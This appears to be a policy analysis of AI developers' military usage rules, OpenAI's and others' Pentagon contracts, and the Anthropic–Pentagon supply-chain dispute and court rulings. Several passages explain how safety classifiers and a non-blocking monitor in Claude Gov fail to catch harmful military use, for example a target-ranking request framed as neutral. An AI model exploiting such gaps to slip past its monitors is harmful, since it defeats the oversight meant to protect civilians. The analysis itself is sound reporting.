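Over the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their weapons rules for ordinary customers. In June 2024 Anthropic's only line on weapons forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" them. Anthropic lengthened the clause in 2025 and again in 2026, but relaxed it in one respect. The 2024 ban on marketing weapons was not limited to illegal sales, so a licensed gun shop would have breached it by using Claude to write its catalogue. The current policy prohibits sales only when they are illegal.

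In January 2024, OpenAI's policy mentioned weapons only as an example under a general rule against harm. By October 2025, it had a separate rule on weapons, which also covered procurement. The 2026 approval rule for national security work restores, in form, part of what OpenAI deleted in 2024, because an army needs approval before it can start work. It also revives an old practice for a small group of customers, since OpenAI required developers to register their applications until late 2022.

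These changes are compatible with the looser treatment of governments. A hobbyist who wants to arm a drone now faces a longer and clearer list of prohibitions than in early 2024, while an intelligence agency can ask for an exception. OpenAI's policy used to bar everyone from using its models for warfare, but now lets the company decide which governments may use them and for what.

### Competition, democracy and defence

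The companies' main argument is about competition between states. Clegg wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build open-source models, and that a global standard would emerge "whether the United States engages or not". OpenAI says that if authoritarian states have advanced AI and the United States and its allies do not, the balance of power could shift against democratic government and the rule of law. It also argues that accountable institutions, rather than a few private companies, should decide how governments use AI.

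These are good reasons to work with armed forces, but weaker reasons to drop a ban on weapons. Google's 2018 principles already allowed the company to support the military in cybersecurity, training and rescue. To justify removing the weapons clause, Google would need to argue that democracies need its help with weapons too, and Manyika and Hassabis did not make that argument. A company can also cite competition to relax any remaining limit, as long as a rival state is making progress.

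The companies have also pointed to defensive uses, such as OpenAI's work with DARPA and Anthropic's early warnings for diplomats. OpenAI no longer allows only defensive uses. Its 2026 principles reject a categorical line between offence and defence because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. That is a reasonable point about military operations, but the DARPA work OpenAI used to explain its 2024 change therefore gave little indication of how far the change would eventually reach.

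### Whether a voluntary pledge gives assurance

Critics object that a promise means little if the company can drop it whenever it likes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argued in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language and should honour the original ones. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording was also vague and raised questions about enforcement.

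The record mostly supports them. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, but it is hard to say what it prevented. Google had already decided to leave Project Maven when it published the principles, so the employees who protested deserve the credit for that decision. Nothing in Google's or OpenAI's published rules slowed the companies down when they changed their minds.

Publishing a pledge still had some effect. Because the old wording was public, reporters could show what Google and OpenAI had removed. Both companies then had to answer questions about it, an embarrassment that a company avoids if it never makes a pledge.

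Voluntary limits sometimes hold under pressure. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that its contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to add them. It was defending terms in a signed contract, which neither side could change alone. This makes a contract firmer than a public statement of principles, at least until the two sides negotiate the next one.

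OpenAI's 2026 principles can also change in practice without being edited. The company expects its decisions on individual government projects to set precedents, "like a common law system", and to make the principles clearer over time. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. A series of these decisions could gradually widen what counts as "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force while the published wording stayed the same, so outsiders comparing versions of the text would not see the change.

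## Government exceptions and military contracts

Before a government agency can use a commercial AI model for something the public may not do, the developer's usage policy must allow exceptions, the developer must approve the agency and its purpose, the two must agree on a contract, and engineers must set up a model that will do the work. Developers publish their usage policies but much less about the later steps. Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from a few clauses that OpenAI released, a lawsuit and press leaks.

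### From a ban to a permission

One sentence in Anthropic's usage policy allows exceptions for governments. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", tailored to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harms. The sentence does not exclude any rule from these changes, so Anthropic could use it to relax even the weapons ban for an army.

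A separate help page was stricter as of December 2025. In it, Anthropic kept its ban on "the design or use of weapons" even for agencies with an exception and limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of its safety framework for less dangerous models.

That page is hard to reconcile with reports of how the US military has used Claude. Lawfare, citing The Washington Post, wrote that Claude was proposing targets for the 2026 campaign in Iran through the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's software for combining battlefield intelligence. Anthropic forbids the public to build targeting software or to use Claude for battlefield management. Either its contract allowed more than the help page described, or the company does not count proposing targets to an officer as using a weapon. The contract probably did allow more, since Anthropic objected to only two uses in its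 talks with the Pentagon, and neither was proposing targets.

OpenAI has published more about how it reviews a government's request. Its principles for national security partnerships, adopted in July 2026 with help from the national security lawyer David Kris, favour the United States and its allies. OpenAI also considers how democratic the government is, how well it protects individual rights, who oversees the agency and what the deployment might do, so an alliance alone is not enough. A government that meets these criteria still needs approval for each use. OpenAI may narrow or end a partnership if the partner repeatedly departs from the principles.

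The principles rule out four kinds of use for every government:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- automated decisions about a person's rights, liberty or safety, such as a finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest;
- force without appropriate human judgment and accountability;
- evasion of the law or of oversight, including any help with war crimes.

For OpenAI, human judgment over the use of force means that people must make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the area and the length of time. They need not decide on "every discrete system action". Suppose a commander sends twenty drones into a valley for an hour to destroy air-defence radars, and software on the drones finds and attacks the radars. The drones are autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 because they select their own targets. OpenAI's principles could still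 allow them because the commander chose the type of target, the area and the length of time.

The principles can also be stricter than a rule that only requires a human in the loop. OpenAI wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", a standard that approving each target in a few seconds might not meet. It warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess what it produces.

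After approval and a contract, the developer still has technical work to do, because a model trained for the public may refuse tasks that the contract allows. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank people as targets for drone strikes. The developer can train a different version, change the filters around the model, or both. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, was the first to supply custom models to national security customers and the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

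The Pentagon sorts those networks by "impact level". Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 holds classified data, and level 7 holds top-secret and other highly sensitive material. Fewer of a developer's staff can see what users ask the model at higher levels, which weakens the developer's usual methods of detecting misuse.

### What the companies agreed to in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) said the money would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks by itself, but it published none of the terms.

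More than 400 pages of contract records came out in September 2026 after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, government officials redacted large parts, but the records still show that the companies were selling more than access to a model.

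All four agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data sets for testing models on military tasks. Google's agreement included briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on using it responsibly. The companies were therefore helping the military decide how to use their models while also setting limits on that use.

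The contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic say they set. That wording is weak evidence that anyone was building weapons, because a cargo drone is also an autonomous system. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts because she sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to assess the dangers of their own products. She wants independent assessors to do it.

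### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its 2025 contract to classified networks. Anthropic had just refused to sign a similar deal without firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day OpenAI published some of its contract clauses, which are less absolute than the three "red lines" it listed: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

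The main contract clause allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", provided that any use complies with the law, fits the military's operational needs and follows established protocols for safety and oversight. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, a legal analysis for the research lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that these conditions add little, because a lawful purpose already complies with the law and the military decides what its operations require. Protocols might have been a real limit, but they argue that none are well established for this technology and that the military could write them itself.

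The weapons clause is conditional. OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". What it forbids therefore depends on rules outside the contract:

| What law or Department policy requires | What the clause forbids |
|---|---|
| A person approves each target | The model choosing a target and ordering the attack by itself |
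| A person sets the area, the time and the type of target | The model going beyond those limits, though it may choose targets within them |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment", as in Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, because the directive does not say how much control judgment requires |
| No human control | Nothing |

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written with advice from a specialist in national security law, found general laws on the use of armed force but none specifically on autonomous weapons. Those are regulated only by the policy of the Department, which is also the customer, and the White House ordered it to revise the directive in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likewise told critics of the deal that, apart from the law, the Pentagon has promised only to follow a policy that it can change whenever it wants.

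A second conditional clause forbids the system to make other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". The agreement then cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before deployment. That sentence assumes that AI will be used in such systems and does not bar OpenAI's models from them.

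OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must meet today's standards even if the government loosens the rules. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld think a court would disagree. Lawyers who want a contract to follow the law as it stood on a certain date say so explicitly in a "freezing clause", which is common in international investment contracts. The published text has no such clause. Howard and Versweyveld also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a dispute over failed savings banks. They say the Supreme Court read a promise in that case to comply with "applicable" regulations as including later ones.

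Some of their other precedents are less relevant. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free railway passes they held under a contract because Congress had since banned such passes. The case shows that a contract cannot protect conduct that a new law forbids. OpenAI's critics fear the reverse, that a new policy will permit what the old one forbade. An army can obey a looser policy and still keep a stricter promise to a supplier. OpenAI could therefore have secured the protection it describes, but whether it did depends on whether the promise is written in its contract.

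The dated reference to the directive is OpenAI's best evidence that it did. But the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the weapons clause mentions "Department policy" without a date. Mulligan's statement shows what OpenAI intended, but a court would also want to know what the Pentagon understood. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, sided with the critics. OpenAI may have better wording in the unpublished parts, though it had every reason to publish its best wording.

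OpenAI tightened the surveillance clauses within days but made no comparable change to the weapons clause. The original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow the military to pick up information about Americans while watching someone else. Before the additions, Tech Policy Press had asked OpenAI to define mass domestic surveillance and say which forms it considered legal.

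### Classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI has argued that its technical safeguards matter more than contract wording. It runs the safety controls itself, including classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers and flag or block forbidden ones. It also says staff with security clearances will be "in the loop".

A classifier can detect a request to guide a drone towards a crowd. A request to rank forty vehicles in a satellite image by military value is harder to classify, because the classifier has no information about how the ranking will be used. The text looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or a program will send it straight to a missile battery, and the contract forbids at most the second use.

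It is also unclear what OpenAI may do if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The company says it has "full discretion" over its safety controls, but it has also agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, and the published clauses do not settle which takes precedence. The answer may be in the "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, but officials blacked out that whole section before giving the document to The Intercept.

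According to unredacted parts of the amendment, the cleared engineers help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to settings that include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer at a command would learn much more about how officers use the model than one in San Francisco. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for the customer, and nothing published gives the engineer a say in individual strikes. OpenAI also promises safety researchers, who are to help improve the systems "over time".

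### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's agreement covers only models that run in cloud data centres. The company says fully autonomous weapons would need *edge deployment*, in which the model runs on a local device such as the drone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon that makes its own decisions in battle cannot depend on a connection that an enemy could cut.

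That is a good argument about a drone that has to find targets on its own through heavy jamming. It does not cover every weapon that fits the directive's definition, which does not depend on where the computer is. A drone could send pictures to a data centre, where a model picks out a lorry and sends back the order to attack without human approval. The reply might take a few seconds, which would be too slow for steering in the last moments of an attack. But software on the drone can do that steering, and a parked lorry will still be there. Anthropic assumes this kind of remote control in its hardware rules, which require a drone under Claude's command to reach a safe state when the connection fails. A well-equipped army would defeat this arrangement by jamming the link, but not every enemy can do so.

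Anthropic considered a cloud-only limit in its talks with the Pentagon but was not satisfied with it. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, which relied on a source familiar with the negotiations, the company saw no sharp line between cloud and edge. Drones can already share a mesh network, in which each device relays signals for the others, and that network can include cloud data centres. Anthropic expected the armed forces to keep those connections as strong as possible, because access to a better model makes a drone more capable.

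Language models are already close to this kind of use. OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026) records that OpenAI supplied technology for a $100 million contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders. Its role was to turn a commander's words into digital instructions, and excluded flying the drones or controlling weapons. Translating an order differs from choosing a target, but that difference depends on the limits of OpenAI's role, not on whether the model runs in a data centre. Google left the same contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

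A model can also choose targets before any weapon is launched. For example, a cloud model could read a night's intelligence and produce a list of coordinates for missiles that carry no AI. Cloud-only deployment does not determine whether an officer approves each target or the list goes straight to the launchers.

Claude reportedly did similar work in Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all the Maven work had since moved to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both. OpenAI's contract permits help with targeting as long as any human control that policy requires remains in place.

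The danger in that arrangement is that operators will approve an AI system's proposals too quickly. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the directive, worries more about generals trusting their dashboards too much than about killer drones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to consider each proposal. That would prevent the most automatic approvals, but it is not enough time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school.

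The cloud limit also applies only to models that OpenAI hosts. The company has released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it cannot monitor or switch off those copies. CSET (2025) noted that the US military and its contractors had shown interest in using these models as a basis for secure offline systems.

Cloud deployment gives OpenAI practical control. OpenAI can update its classifiers remotely, and it could withdraw a model if the Pentagon broke the contract. This makes misuse easier to notice and stop, which is a weaker safeguard than OpenAI's claim that powering autonomous weapons "cannot happen" implies.

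### "Minimal refusal rates"

A version of OpenAI's contract in the released records, labelled P00003, appears to conflict with the company's account of its safeguards. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to P00003.

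OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Jacob Bliss, speaking for the Pentagon, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

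The government's handling of the document makes it hard to know whom to believe. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow later. A Pentagon official who had promised a full explanation stopped replying.

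The Pentagon may well have sent out the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough to be embarrassing if it is false. The signed document of 6 February does not rule out a wrong file, because P00003 could have kept its number while its wording changed. The February amendment has a section with the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but officials redacted all the text under it. The corrected document would settle the question, but it does not appear to be public.

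Even if the phrase had survived, its meaning would be open to argument. Khlaaf thinks it probably refers to a model with few safeguards or none. But an analyst who studies nerve agents needs a model that will discuss them, and a company could remove those refusals while still training the model to refuse other requests. OpenAI has said it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models. Its military models could still have fewer guardrails than the one the public uses, and OpenAI has not said how they compare.

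### Eight agreements and few published terms

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. It named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), and added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The agreements cover impact levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use".

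Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI build frontier models, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide data centres, and Nvidia is best known for chips. Reflection, a young company, had not yet released a model. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear that day which of the eight already had permission to operate on the classified networks.

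Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Until then, Anthropic had been the only one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers whose models were used in its classified work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the change long overdue and said users can learn each model's faults by comparing several. She also wanted users to be trained against automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine.

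Having more suppliers also makes the military less dependent on any one of them. When only one developer had models on the classified networks, its objections could delay work. Now the military can give a task that one company refuses to another with looser terms.

Google's terms seem looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported, drawing partly on The Information, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The contract apparently states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Tom's Hardware adds that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

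What is known of the three model developers' terms compares as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses | Reportedly similar |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Should not be used without appropriate human oversight and control | Not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
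| Source of the wording | Clauses that OpenAI published | Press reports | None published |

Google's weapons wording is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because it does not depend on what Department policy requires. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and a standard of appropriate oversight is of little use to a company that cannot veto a decision. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the language "aspirational", with "no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

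Less is known about xAI, which agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Oracle (2026) described its own agreement as "for lawful use". The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but it was still waiting for both companies' classified agreements, which may contain one.

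The same approach could spread beyond the armed forces. Lawfare reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. If the government adopts it, a supplier's usage policy would do little to restrict any federal customer.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the Pentagon had told Congress and the public nothing of substance about the eight agreements beyond the standard of lawful use. She asked for their full text and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and gave Hegseth two weeks to answer.

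Some secrecy is reasonable because a contract may reveal which systems the military is building. The government cited military secrecy and commercial confidentiality for its redactions, but neither is a strong reason to hide the limits on use. OpenAI published several of its own limits without obvious damage to either.

Two days after Warren's letter, OpenAI published its principles. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied them to the company's existing Pentagon work, called them consistent with its February restrictions and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. But the principles are not part of the contract. If the Pentagon wanted drones to hunt without limits of time or area, and its own policy allowed that, the principles would forbid OpenAI to help, while the published contract clauses would not forbid the Pentagon to use OpenAI's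 models.

Warren also asked whether OpenAI's May contract has the same wording as its February one. Evans said in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but OpenAI has not published the May text.

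## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its bans on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the company's last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused. The government then tried to bar the company from federal and military business, and two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

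### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

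By January 2026, the usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Either Anthropic had relaxed its 2024 ban on malicious cyber operations by such agencies, or it did not count lawful military hacking as malicious. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to obey those two rules. The company could not see what officers asked Claude. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Once a model was running on a military system, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

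### The Maduro raid and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract wording.

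On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, but not what Claude did. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon and had talked to its partners only about routine technical matters.

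The court record does not show who was right. Lin could not tell from it whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality, and found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it punished the company, that Anthropic had no objection. Still, a commander could reasonably worry that a supplier that asked about one raid might object to a later one.

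Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the armed forces. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to them and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

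Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth soon announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### What the designation does

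A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone could use to spy on or disable the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the government had historically reserved the designation for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

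| | Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Commit sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, which alone can review such cases |
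| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

The section 3252 designation barred Anthropic from supplying technology for national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. These include systems for intelligence, weapons and commanding forces. The 2018 law supports a wider exclusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes this exclusion as barring the military and its contractors from using Claude. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, specifies that contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts.

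Hegseth went much further in his post, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that order, a firm that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude even to answer emails from civilian customers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

They also told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation allowed contractors to use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor with a general licence could use Claude to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon forbade it by other means.

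### What each side argued

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It objected to mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei added in his emails that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would make the objection to surveillance more serious.

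Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not be able to constrain a lawful military operation. The official who spoke to Axios said that there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the military could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is right, the military would have had to make that call even during a missile attack.

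In a memo of 2 March supporting the designation, Michael raised a concern beyond the contract terms, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to models on military systems, and the government did not rebut it. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from model updates.

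The argument about updates is stronger. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could train one to refuse tasks that the previous version performed. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every version before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, but tests cannot cover everything that might happen in a war. However, other developers could also train their models to refuse such tasks, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

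Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, thinks Lin underestimated the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. This uncertainty exists even if the supplier is honest, because officers would need to know where "fully autonomous" begins, which the Pentagon's directive does not always make clear.

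### Whether the models are reliable enough

Anthropic based its claim about reliability on its own training and testing of Claude, but Lin's summary of the emails gives no error rates. The Pentagon also has test results. Evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with human responses and with baselines from other models. Lin describes these tests but gives no scores.

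The court treated as undisputed the more general claims that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. This supports Anthropic's caution, but it does not show how often Claude would attack the wrong target.

The appeals judges also doubted Claude's reliability, but they suggested at the hearing in May that its unpredictability helped to justify excluding it. Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is at least as good a reason not to let Claude, or a rival model, select and attack targets by itself.

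The number of wrong attacks depends on where a weapon searches as well as how accurately it classifies targets, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to predict it. Suppose software correctly classifies 99% of both military and civilian vehicles, and searches a district with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones. It would correctly identify about ten military vehicles and mistake about ten civilian ones for military, so roughly half of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. In a desert with 990 tanks and 10 civilian lorries, the same software would probably attack no more than one lorry.

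A useful test would therefore need a realistic mix of targets and civilians, along with the smoke, jamming and decoys found in battle. Human crews should face the same scenes, since they misidentify targets too. Even realistic Pentagon prompts that imitate office or intelligence work would reveal little about target identification.

The Pentagon defended its demand in both courts mainly by arguing about control and trust, rather than by showing that Claude was ready for such work.

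### Lin's ruling

Lin first blocked the government's measures on 26 March and permanently struck down most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures even without the speech.

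She relied heavily on timing and on the government's own words. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company clearances and praise. The government punished the company a day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon's demand. In his memo, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

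Other evidence suggested that officials did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that the law is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

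The judge ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

Lin's final order voids the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and stops agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. The Pentagon can still switch from Claude to another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

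### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

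Katsas wrote the final opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. The opinion centers on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account from a small news site, explains that the majority took the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

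Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions. According to Stanciuc, the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

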